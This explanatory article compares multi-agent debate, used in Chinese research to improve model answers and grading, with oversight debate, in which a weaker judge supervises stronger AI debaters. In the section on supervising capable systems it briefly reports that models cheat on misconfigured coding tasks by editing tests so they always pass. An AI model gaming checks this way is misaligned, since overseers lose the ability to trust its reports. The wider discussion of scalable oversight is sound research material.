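# Multi-agent debate in Chinese AI research: a reasoning aid rather than a method of oversight

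## Two uses of debate between AI systems

Debate between AI systems is a family of methods in which two or more language models, or several copies of one, exchange written arguments about a question. A script sends the question to each model, collects the replies, and pastes them into the next message to every model, along with an instruction to criticise the other side or to reconsider. It repeats this for a few rounds. A model that argues is called a debater, and in some experiments people take that role. Many designs add a judge, which is a further model or a person who reads the transcript and decides the outcome.

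Researchers use debate between AI systems in two ways. Multi-agent debate aims to improve the models' answers or their evaluations of text. In oversight debate, two AI systems argue before a judge less capable or less informed than they are, so that the judge can supervise them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed oversight debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers in China have built many multi-agent debate systems but have published little on oversight debate. Transcripts of the two can look almost identical, so it is easy to mistake work on one for work on the other.

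### The problem of supervising a more capable system

Developers train modern models partly by having a grader score their outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the grading. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a case where it cannot, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The instructions are loose, and many choices have several defensible options. Some rules are also unstated, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper hard to grade, and grading errors matter because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. Li and colleagues note that models often cheat in slightly misconfigured programming exercises by editing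 the tests so that they always pass.

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others on sight even if they cannot perform them, such as a robot's backflip. Scalable oversight concerns harder tasks, where the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to find. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system under review, and that the method has to stay reliable even though the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning.

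### One question, two designs

A puzzle about circles shows how the two uses differ. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it is back where it started. How many times does A turn? The answer is 4. If A has radius r, then B has radius 3r, and the centre of A travels along a circle of radius 4r, which is 8πr long. A turns once for every 2πr its centre travels, so it turns four times. The tempting answer is 3, because B's circumference is three times A's, but A would turn three times only if it rolled that distance along a straight line, and going around B adds one more turn.

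The question appeared in May 1982 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The intended answer was 3, and the correct answer, 4, was not among the five options. The College Board had to rescore the mathematics section for 300,000 students after three of them proved the error, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). This was a small failure of supervision, because the people who wrote the answer key missed the flaw, and a model trained against that key would have been rewarded for answering 3.

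*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the same puzzle to illustrate a framework built at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent. One debater starts from the answer 3. Another, instructed to disagree, replies that A turns three times about its own centre and once more by travelling around B, which makes 4. A judge, also a language model, then adopts 4. The debaters oppose each other, but their instructions include the line "our objective is to find the correct answer", and a debate succeeds if its final answer matches the key.

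A judge is optional in this kind of debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and write new ones. After a round or two, the copies almost always agreed. The researchers wanted a copy that started with 3 to switch to 4 after reading a better derivation. The natural alternative is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common. If most of the samples give the tempting answer 3, the vote returns 3. Debate could in principle lead the majority to switch to the minority answer, but it could also lead the minority to abandon it.

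Now suppose that the judge is a person who remembers how circumferences work, believes the answer is 3 and could not derive the path of A's centre. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The defender of 3 lays B's circumference out as a straight line and counts A's turns along it. The defender of 4 needs a step small enough for this judge to check, and can use two equal coins. If the reasoning behind 3 were right, a coin rolling around an equal coin would turn once. It turns twice, and Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* invites readers to try it. The judge can do so on a table top in a few seconds, without following the derivation, and will then know that the argument for 3 leaves out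 a turn.

The defender of 3 can still reply that the question never states a frame of reference. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) found this omission when they examined the question for the testing service in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, and almost no one who met the problem noticed it. Circle A does turn three times if its rotation is measured against the line joining the two centres rather than against the page. A debater rewarded for winning has every reason to raise this, whatever the people who set the question had in mind, and the judge then has to decide which reading is fair. In the 2018 game, a debater that switches its argument loses, so it would lose by moving from 3 to 4, a change that Du and colleagues count as success.

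The researchers running such an experiment already know the answer. They want to compare how often judges like this one decide correctly with and without a debate. Earlier experiments used similar puzzles. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports that OpenAI's 2020 debate experiments, which had human debaters, relied mainly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

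### Four questions to ask of a debate study

The two runs of the puzzle differ in four ways, and each difference suggests a question to ask about any study of debate. The table shows the typical answers.

| Question | Multi-agent debate | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | No one, a vote, or a model | A person, or a model standing in for one |
| Is the judge weaker than the debaters? | Usually not; often it is a copy of the same model | Yes, by design |
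| What earns a debater its reward? | A correct final answer, which all the debaters share | Winning over the judge, at the other debater's expense |
| What do the researchers measure, and against what? | Accuracy of the final answer, against one model alone or a vote among samples | Accuracy of the judge's decision, against the judge alone or with a single adviser |

Real studies don't fit the table so neatly. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that most multi-agent debate systems for problem-solving reach their answer by majority vote, by consensus or through a judge, so the presence of a judge does little to show which use a system serves. Specialists also classify the same paper differently. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) groups the framework of Liang and colleagues with the 2018 OpenAI proposal, as adversarial debate settled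 by a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) groups it with the work of Du and colleagues, as discussion and voting aimed at better reasoning. The first grouping is right about form, since the framework has opposing sides and a judge. The second is right about purpose, which matters more for telling the two uses apart, although "voting" poorly describes a system with a judge.

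A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it is less capable or because it lacks information they have. Elasky and colleagues created a gap in capability. In one of their pairings on abstract logic puzzles, the debating model could solve 62.5% of the problems by itself and the judging model 12.5%. Other researchers create a gap in information, for example by letting the debaters read a story and hiding it from the judge. In the circle puzzle, the first kind of judge would be bad at geometry, while the second would be good at geometry but would not have seen the figure. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call the information gap a poor proxy for the capability gap, because a person can catch a contradiction more easily than make up for missing expertise. That seems right, so a result with a hidden text does not automatically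 carry over to a judge who has all the information but understands too little of it. Using a weaker judge also doesn't necessarily make a study about supervision. Liang and colleagues tried a smaller model as judge of a stronger one's debates, but to learn how the choice of judge affects the quality of a translation.

"Reward" is a loose term here, because many of these experiments involve no training and the reward is just the goal that researchers write into the instructions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, sort designs by that goal. Competitive debaters try to win the judge over to their side, consensus-seeking debaters try to reach agreement, and collaborative debaters try to give the judge as much true and relevant information as they can. Each goal can fail in its own way. A competitive debater defending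 the answer 3 will keep pressing a bad argument for as long as it works. A consensus-seeking debater that had answered 4 may give up that answer for the sake of agreement, and Chen and colleagues saw strong models abandon correct judgments in this way when they had a weaker partner.

Debate used for oversight can also be cooperative. In the design of Jiang and colleagues, two strong models work together to make the task easier for a weaker judge. They may adopt each other's answers, and they try to isolate the premise on which they still differ. The framework from Tsinghua and Tencent, by contrast, makes debaters compete but is not used for oversight. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their design, which is that it assumes models that broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. A zero-sum game is appealing partly because it gives each debater a motive to expose the other's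 lies, so the judge does not have to assume that either is honest.

The two uses differ most sharply in what researchers measure. On grade-school mathematics problems, Du and colleagues report 77% correct answers from a single model, 81% from a majority vote among several copies and 85% after debate. These figures measure the models' own accuracy, since the experiment has no judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured the accuracy of human judges. They asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology they believed, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debaters' own accuracy could not change, because one always argued for the true statement and the other for the false one. Judges did not improve under consultancy,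 the standard comparison in this line of work, in which one adviser argues for one answer before the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

### Counting work as Chinese or Western

Chinese work means research whose lead authors were at institutions in China when they did it, whatever their nationality. The framework from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tencent clearly qualifies. The origin of the models does not matter. Pulici and colleagues, who work mostly at Bosch and in Munich, trained a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but their study is still European. Some papers are harder to classify. The first author of the study that sorts debates by their goals belonged to the Chinese University of Hong Kong and did the work as an intern at RIKEN, a Japanese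 research institute, with colleagues in both places. The study could reasonably be called Chinese or Japanese, so it is safest to treat it as mixed.

"Western" is just as rough a label. Most of the team behind the experiment with human judges and Claude Opus 4.5 works in Argentina, with others in Italy, France and Spain. Many Western researchers, like those in China, also use debate to get better answers rather than for oversight. Du and colleagues, whose method is purely an aid to reasoning, were at MIT and Google, and American and European groups have since produced a good deal of multi-agent debate research. The narrower question is why oversight debate, which has developed alongside that work in the West, has so few counterparts in China.

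## Debate to make a model reconsider its answer

The simplest way to have a language model check its work is self-reflection, in which the model answers a question, criticises its own answer and answers again. This did not help on the circle puzzle. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model widely used in 2023, answered 3, stated that it had understood the problem and applied the right formula, and answered 3 again. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, which presents a framework from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tencent, starts from this kind of failure. It was released in May 2023, and an expanded version was published in 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The paper is the best source for the case for debate as a reasoning aid, because it identifies a specific fault in self-reflection and tests debate on questions that bring the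 fault out.

### Degeneration-of-Thought

Liang and colleagues call the fault Degeneration-of-Thought. Once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest three causes. The model may have learned a bias from its training data, which distorts its review as much as its first answer. The model may also resist changing a position it has already stated. And it gets no outside feedback, so it can rely only on the reasoning that misled it.

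An opponent gives the model feedback it would otherwise lack and counters its reluctance to change its answer. Liang and colleagues argue that the opponent also corrects the model's biases. This is harder to believe for their main experiments, because both debaters were copies of one model with the same training data.

To measure the fault, they took questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly and had it either reflect alone or debate a copy of itself for five rounds. They coded by hand whether each new stance contradicted the one before (1) or kept to it (0), and averaged the codes. Disagreement was low in self-reflection and higher in debate. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 rarely contradicted itself when left alone. It is weaker evidence for debate, since a debater told to disagree will score highly whether or not its objections are any good. None of the experiments separates the three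 causes.

### How a debate runs

By default GPT-3.5 plays three roles: an affirmative debater, a negative debater and a judge. The procedure has five steps.

1. Opening prompts give the participants the question and the rules. The debaters learn that they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer. The judge learns that it must evaluate both sides at the end of each round.
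2. The affirmative debater answers with reasons. The negative debater objects and offers an alternative.
3. The script adds each message to a shared history, H, which both debaters read before they write again.
4. After each round the judge reads H and makes a stopping decision, J_d(H). The decision is True if the judge thinks the debate has produced a correct solution, and False otherwise.
5. If the decision is False, the debaters go another round, up to a limit of three. When the debate ends, the judge extracts the final answer from the history: a = J_e(H).

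The judge has no answer key, so J_d(H) records only its opinion that the answer is right. The prompt layout also matters. Each debater's own earlier messages are labeled as its own, while its opponent's are presented as user messages that open with "I disagree with you". GPT-3.5 therefore receives the objection as if it came from someone else, which doesn't happen in self-reflection.

One of the test sentences is 吃掉敌人一个师. The verb 吃掉 literally means "eat up", but here it means "wipe out", and the reference translation is "Destroy a division of the enemy". GPT-3.5 wrote "Eat up an enemy division", with or without self-reflection, and so did the stronger GPT-4. In the debate, the affirmative debater began with the same translation. The negative debater proposed "Eliminate an enemy division", arguing that 吃掉 can mean "annihilate" in a military context. The judge saw merit in both and stated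 no preference, so the debate continued. The affirmative debater replied that "eliminate" loses the image of devouring the enemy, and the negative debater answered that 吃掉 often describes the complete destruction of a force. The judge then chose "eliminate".

The negative debater cited no dictionary or example for its claim about military usage. GPT-3.5, as judge, could compare the claim with what it had learned of Chinese, but a judge who read only English would have had to trust it.

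An objection can help even when it is mistaken. In another question, Alice climbs a hill at 1 metre per second and comes down at 3, and the debaters must find her average speed. The affirmative debater averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative debater objected, wrongly, that finding the average requires knowing the distance. The affirmative debater replied that the distance up equals the distance down, and the negative debater then solved the problem. If the slope has length d, Alice covers 2d in d/1 + d/3 = 4d/3 seconds, so her average speed is 1.5 metres per second. The affirmative debater accepted this answer. Its remark about equal distances had helped its opponent, which would have been a mistake in the zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues.

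### Results with the models of 2023

On the final set of 200 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5 answered 26.0% correctly alone, 29.5% with self-consistency, and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a better model, answered 51.0% correctly alone. Debate therefore solved 15 more questions than self-consistency but 28 fewer than GPT-4. The first version of the study had 50 questions, and Liang and colleagues enlarged the set partly by writing variants of existing ones, so the 200 questions are not all independent tests.

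The translation test used 1,000 Chinese sentences that are easy to misread. In 200 of them, the difficulty is a word with several meanings, such as 吃掉. Three professional translators rated the output for these 200 from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it. The average rating was 3.14 for GPT-3.5, 3.41 for GPT-4, 3.43 for GPT-3.5 with self-reflection, and 3.78 for GPT-3.5 with debate. On COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation, debate and GPT-4 both scored 82.0, and GPT-3.5 alone scored 80.3. Self-reflection did help here, so Degeneration-of-Thought does not always prevent a model from improving its own answer.

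Both tests use questions on which first impressions mislead, which favours an instruction to object to the first answer. The same instruction could do harm where the first answer is usually right. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by running more ordinary tests. On grade-school mathematics, debate scored 73.8%, against 70.2% for a single answer with step-by-step reasoning. The scores were 65.2% and 56.4% on questions about dates, and 58.8% and 57.2% on questions about coloured objects. However, the appendix that reports these scores does not compare debate with self-consistency, and on the counter-intuitive questions debate generated 2.46 times as much text as a single answer. A separate literature examines whether debate beats a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

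More debate did not always improve the answers. When Liang and colleagues forced the judge to extract a translation after every round, the score was highest after the first round, but even that was lower than the score when the judge could stop the debate early. Using more than two debaters also lowered translation quality. The researchers attribute this to the length of the transcript, in which models lose track of what others have argued.

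The researchers also varied the instructions about disagreement, from requiring full consensus to requiring the debaters to disagree on every point. Some conflict helped, but the strictest version, which produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, did not produce the best translations. The researchers suspect that too much conflict led the debaters to try to win instead of looking for the truth. Oversight debate relies on debaters trying to win, and leaves it to the judge to reach a correct decision from their arguments.

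Newer reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, also tend to keep their first answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models on mathematics problems, comparing each candidate answer in a model's reasoning with the next. Over 90% of the reflections between candidates left the answer unchanged, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Many of the unchanged answers were correct, so the 90% figure overstates the fault. Still, the text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

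A Tencent team that included two of the researchers who first proposed the debate framework found the opposite fault. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models often drop a promising approach too early on hard problems. Wrong responses contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones. More than 70% of the wrong responses included at least one approach that could have led to the correct answer, according to an automatic check by two other models. The same model can have both faults, jumping between approaches before it reaches an answer and then clinging to that answer. But a model that drops good ideas would probably gain more from a critic that made it finish them than from an opponent that suggested new ones.

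There is also less room for improvement on easy tests. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a model with only 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 97% alone on a mathematics task and 100% after debate. Many other small models scored between 96% and 100% alone. Debate did little for the weak models. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 35% to 37%. Harder questions still leave room for improvement. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that debate between two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, considerably raised their accuracy on questions about cause and effect, especially the hardest ones.

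### The experiment with a weaker judge

One experiment in the framework paper looks very much like oversight debate. Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 in some of the roles with Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, and scored the resulting translations with COMET. The table also shows each model's score on its own, as an average over the test's three types of ambiguity, weighted by the number of sentences of each type.

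| Debaters | Judge | COMET score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b | 83.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | GPT-3.5 | 80.4 |
| None: GPT-3.5 alone | None | 83.6 |
| None: Vicuna-13b alone | None | 79.0 |

Liang and colleagues concluded that strong debaters with a weak judge work better than weak debaters with a strong judge. This is useful for someone who wants good translations and can use strong models in only one role. The result may not support the broader reading that debate let a weak model get good work out of strong ones, although Vicuna-13b scored 79.0 when it translated alone and 83.2 when it judged a debate between stronger models.

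The rest of the table undermines this. GPT-3.5 scored 83.6 with no debate and no judge, slightly more than two copies of it scored in a debate with Vicuna-13b as judge. Human ratings were slightly higher for the debate, at 3.47 compared with 3.42 for GPT-3.5 alone. The debate's output was therefore about as good as what GPT-3.5 first wrote.

The average score is a poor measure of the judge because it also depends on the quality of the debaters' translations. Suppose the better of the two translations in a debate scores b on average, the worse scores w, and the judge picks the better one with probability p. The final score will be roughly w + p(b − w). If two strong debaters wrote translations worth, say, 85 and 82, a judge who chose at random would still average 83.5. Even a perfect judge would get a low score if both translations were poor, and that may be the only reason for the 80.4.

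An oversight test would have to measure how often the judge chooses the correct answer after a debate. Liang and colleagues could have run one, because their dataset supplies a correct and an incorrect translation for each sentence. They could have assigned one translation to each GPT-3.5 debater, told both to win, and counted how often Vicuna-13b chose the correct one. If Vicuna-13b did better than it did without any arguments, that would show the arguments had helped. A comparison with consultancy, where one GPT-3.5 adviser defends one translation, would show whether having an opponent made the difference. If stronger debaters led the same judge to more correct choices, there would be some reason to expect the method to keep working as models improve. Liang and colleagues ran none of these comparisons, and their question about translation quality did not require them.

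They did examine the judge's choices in another experiment, which used the 200 sentences with ambiguous words, and found what they describe as a bias towards the judge's own model. When GPT-3.5 was the affirmative debater and GPT-4 the negative, a GPT-3.5 judge chose GPT-4's translation 114 times and GPT-3.5's 78 times, with 8 ties. A GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's 136 times and GPT-3.5's 52 times. After the debaters swapped sides, the GPT-4 judge still preferred GPT-4's translations, by 120 to 77.

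Either bias or competence could explain the shift from 114 to 136. GPT-4 was the better translator when each model worked alone, and a better judge should recognise better translations more often. The GPT-3.5 judge favoured the other model's work, which simple self-preference would not predict. Separating the two explanations would again require knowing how often each judge picked the correct translation. The warning still matters, because a judge that shares a debater's blind spots may find that debater's errors convincing.

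### Two other designs from May 2023

Two other groups released debate methods in the same month, and they settled disagreements differently. Liang and colleagues relied on a judge. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), led from the Harbin Institute of Technology, looked for consensus between different models in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*.

FORD, the framework of Xiong and colleagues, has three steps. Each model first chooses an answer and explains it. If the answers differ, the models take turns to rebut each other or concede, until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. A summary then gives the conclusion, and if the models still disagree, all the arguments count equally. Xiong and colleagues measured disagreement with INCON, the share of questions on which the models' answers are not all the same.

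INCON shows why debate between different models might help. On seven sets of commonsense questions, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, were almost equally accurate, averaging 79.21% and 79.31%. But they disagreed on roughly 20% to 30% of the questions in most sets, so each often got questions right that the other got wrong. Debate between them raised the average to 81.63%. Debate between two versions of ChatGPT, which made similar mistakes, raised it less, to 80.05%.

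A strong model can lose accuracy when it debates weaker ones. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-4 alone scored 95.21%. GPT-4 and ChatGPT together scored 92.71% after debate, and adding text-davinci-003 lowered the group's score to 86.02%. ChatGPT accepted GPT-4's answer on about 89% of the questions they disputed, but on some of the rest GPT-4 dropped a correct answer.

Xiong and colleagues also tried a separate judge that was stronger than the debaters. When GPT-4 judged debates between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, average accuracy rose from 81.63% to 82.29%. Accuracy on the physical questions was 85.15%, ten points lower than when GPT-4 answered them itself. Part of the reason is that FORD holds a debate only when the models disagree, so GPT-4 did not judge the questions on which both made the same mistake. A strong judge is a sensible choice for improving the answers of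 weak debaters, but oversight debate has to work with a judge weaker than the debaters.

Du and colleagues used no judge and mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds of debate. On arithmetic expressions, one copy scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. Debate could beat the vote because the copies checked one another's working. In some cases the group reached the right answer even though every copy began with a wrong one, which a vote could not have done.

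Their results also independently support the complaint about self-reflection. Asking one copy to criticise its own answer raised arithmetic accuracy to 72.1%, but lowered it from 77.0% to 75.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 63.9% to 57.7% on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each test had only 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over voting in grade-school mathematics is about the size of the margin of error, while its lead in arithmetic is well outside it.

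Du and colleagues found the copies "relatively agreeable", and suggest that training on human feedback may have made them so. Prompts that encouraged each copy to trust its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. But when the copies converged on a wrong answer, they confidently affirmed it and cited one another's agreement. Du and colleagues point out that people assess the debate in the 2018 proposal. A person might have noticed such an error, but nobody assesses the debate in Du and colleagues' own design.

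### Making debate cheaper

Later Chinese work mostly assumed that debate was useful and tried to reduce the computation it requires. Each new debater adds messages that the others have to read, and *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that many recent designs aim to reduce this reading. *GroupDebate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Science and Technology of China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beihang University, reports that five rounds of debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 could raise accuracy on arithmetic from 50% to 98%. However, the debate used 101 times as many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

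The amount of text the debaters process grows quickly as debaters and rounds are added. With M debaters and T rounds, every debater reads every other debater's message in every round, for a total of about M²T messages read. If each debater also rereads the earlier rounds, that adds about MT² more. If the question has length Q and a message has maximum length C, the total grows in proportion to MTQ + (M²T + MT²)C.

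GroupDebate divides the debaters into N groups. In each stage, the members of a group debate among themselves for a couple of rounds. The script then summarises each group's position and passes the summaries to the other groups before the next stage. Debaters now read full messages only from their own group, about M²T/N in all. They also read the summaries of N groups in each of S stages, which adds about MSN. The total becomes MTQ + (M²T/N + MSN)C.

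More groups mean fewer messages but more summaries. The terms for messages and summaries are equal when the number of groups is N = √(MT/S). For M = 8 debaters, T = 4 rounds and S = 2 stages, N is 4, which puts two debaters in each group. The part of the formula that multiplies C then falls from 256 + 128 = 384 to 64 + 64 = 128. These formulas describe growth and leave out constants, so they overstate the practical saving. In the experiments, GroupDebate used up to 51.7% fewer tokens than ordinary debate. Some of that saving comes from discarding old messages, which removes the MT² term, and not from grouping.

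On the same multi-subject exam, four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than two groups of four and were 17% more accurate, perhaps because smaller groups maintain different lines of reasoning for longer. Accuracy fell when debates ran beyond four rounds, much as it had when Liang and colleagues forced the debate to continue.

GroupDebate assigns debaters to groups at random. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, instead choose who reads whom, and revise the choice each round. The researchers, from three universities in Nanjing and Shanghai, treat the debaters as points in a network. A link from debater i to debater j means that j will read i's latest answer. The weight of the link is

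W = (C × R × I) / S.

C is a measure of i's general ability, estimated from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. R is i's average confidence in its own answers, with values capped at 0.8 to restrain overconfident models. I is high when i and j have written dissimilar answers, on the theory that a debater learns more from someone who disagrees. S counts the exchanges that i could have joined but did not, so a debater that has taken little part carries less weight. For each debater, the script averages the weights of all incoming links and removes the links that fall below the average.

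The formula does not account for whether i's answer is right. Its assumption is that a capable, confident model with a different view is worth reading, which is reasonable when no answer key is available. With five small open models, the method shortened the text that each debater had to read by up to 70.79%. Averaged over eight datasets, ordinary debate among all five scored 60.49, a sparse network without the weights scored 62.72, and the full method scored 69.41. More of the gain therefore came from choosing which debaters to read than from reading less.

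Simpler rules may do nearly as well. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) tested a scheme in which each debater reads a few randomly chosen others, with no repeats, and found it highly competitive in accuracy and cost. Sun and colleagues did not include such a scheme in their main comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much of their gain depends on the details of the formula.

GroupDebate and CortexDebate both end with a majority vote among the debaters. Neither needs a judge, strong or weak, because both methods are meant to improve the debaters' own answers.

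## Discussion among model graders: ChatEval and its successors

Models can also debate how to grade an answer. Suppose two chatbots have answered the question "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" and a developer wants to know which did better. The question has no answer key, and older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, track human judgments of open-ended writing poorly. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many developers ask a language model to compare the answers.

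A single model can grade inconsistently. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare two chatbots' answers to 80 questions, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. ChatGPT changed its verdict on 66 questions, although it had been told to ignore the order. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37.

In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Peking University replaced the single grader with a panel of models that discuss the text before settling on a verdict. They took the idea from human annotation, where good practice is to have several people grade the same text because one person's view may be biased or unstable.

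### How the panel works

The graders on a panel are copies of the same model with different role descriptions. The five roles are General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. The Critic, for example, is told to question the others' judgments and to offer an alternative when two answers seem equally good. Chan and colleagues adapted the roles from a study of summarisation, and some of them fit open-ended questions badly. The General Public's description mentions a story and an investigation, and the News Author's job is to check consistency with "the original article", but the questions come with no story or article. If the roles help, it is probably by making the graders differ rather than by adding expertise.

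Chan and colleagues tried three ways of passing messages:

- **One-by-one.** The graders write in a fixed order, and each reads everything the others have written so far.
- **Simultaneous talk.** All the graders write at once, and the script then shares the messages. This removes any advantage from going first.
- **Simultaneous talk with a summariser.** The graders write at once, and another model condenses their messages into a summary for the next round.

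The graders do not have to agree. The panel's verdict is their majority vote when they pick the better of two answers, and their average score when they give scores. The standard panel had two graders, who took turns writing for two rounds.

### What 80 questions can show

The main test used FairEval, a set of 80 questions from Wang and colleagues. For each question, three members of that team had independently marked ChatGPT's answer as better than, equal to or worse than Vicuna-13B's. The majority opinion counted as the correct verdict.

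| Grader | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.8% (43 questions) | 60.0% (48) | 5 questions |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% (49 questions) | 63.8% (51) | 2 questions |

The three annotators scored 68.8%, 70.0% and 76.3% against the same key. These scores are inflated because the key was the annotators' majority vote, which each annotator helped to decide.

Five questions are too few to rule out luck. In the most favourable case, discussion changed exactly five of ChatGPT's verdicts and made all five correct. If each change were equally likely to help or to hurt, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If discussion instead corrected ten verdicts and spoiled five, the net gain would still be five, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. For GPT-4's gain of two, the probability is 50%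 even in the most favourable case.

Wang and colleagues had also come within one question of both results without any discussion among models. They told the model to give its reasons before its scores, sampled three evaluations for each of the two answer orders, and averaged the six. With this method, ChatGPT scored 58.7% and GPT-4 scored 62.5%.

The results from varying the panel are informative, though the same caution applies. When Chan and colleagues gave both graders the same role description, accuracy fell back to 53.8%, the same as ChatGPT alone. They concluded that diverse roles are essential. A likely reason for the drop is that they also set the models to give the same output each time for the same input, so two graders with identical descriptions had little to disagree about. More rounds of discussion brought no clear improvement. With three graders, both simultaneous schemes scored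 55%, one question more than a single grader. One-by-one discussion scored 60% in one experiment and 62.5% in another, a difference as large as GPT-4's whole gain from discussion.

A second test, Topical-Chat, has 60 conversations, each with replies from six systems. People had scored the replies for several qualities, including groundedness, which is how well a reply is based on the facts supplied with the conversation. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and the human scores. It is 1 when both put the replies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

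| Quality | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT panel | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.630 |
| Coherence | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.619 |
| Engagingness | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Groundedness | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.544 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.684 |

Discussion made ChatGPT worse on two qualities and GPT-4 worse on one. Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.3% over G-EVAL, an earlier grading method that scored 0.588 with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone achieved most of that improvement, scoring 0.658 with ChatEval's prompt, and discussion raised that score by 4%. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) cites a gain of "roughly 10-16%" over single-agent prompting, which fits the comparison with G-EVAL but not the comparison with the same model given the same prompt.

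### Alice, Bob and Carol

Chan and colleagues print one discussion, in which three graders named Alice, Bob and Carol compare two chatbots' answers to the question on stress. The first chatbot listed seven pieces of advice and the second listed eight, with much the same content.

Alice leaned towards the second answer because, she said, it was more detailed and added mindfulness, social support and techniques such as aromatherapy and massage. Bob agreed with her but noted that the first answer was more concise, and asked whether the extra detail made the second more helpful. Carol thought the two equally valuable, since some readers prefer brevity. In the second round Alice kept to her view. Bob replied that a person who felt overwhelmed might want the shorter answer, and that it was hard to call either one better. Carol agreed with Bob. The panel's verdict was a tie, which matched the human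 verdict.

Chan and colleagues present this as evidence that discussion captures nuances that a single grader would miss. Bob's point about the overwhelmed reader supports them, because it is a real consideration that Alice's opening left out. But Alice's reasons were partly wrong. The first answer also recommended meditation and deep breathing, which is what the second meant by mindfulness, as well as spending time with friends and joining a support group. Neither Bob nor Carol corrects her in the printed discussion. The test scores only the verdict, so the discussion counts as a full success.

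### Later graders

*M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed successor, grades translations. The team worked at Zhejiang University, except for one member at the National University of Singapore. Like professional annotators, the system marks each error in a translation as major or minor, and it deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

1. Four graders list errors separately, one each for accuracy, fluency, style and terminology.
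2. Two debaters argue over each list. One starts from the original list, and the other from a copy in which every major error has become minor. They stop when they agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the side that started from the original list prevails.
3. A final judge merges the four lists and removes duplicates.

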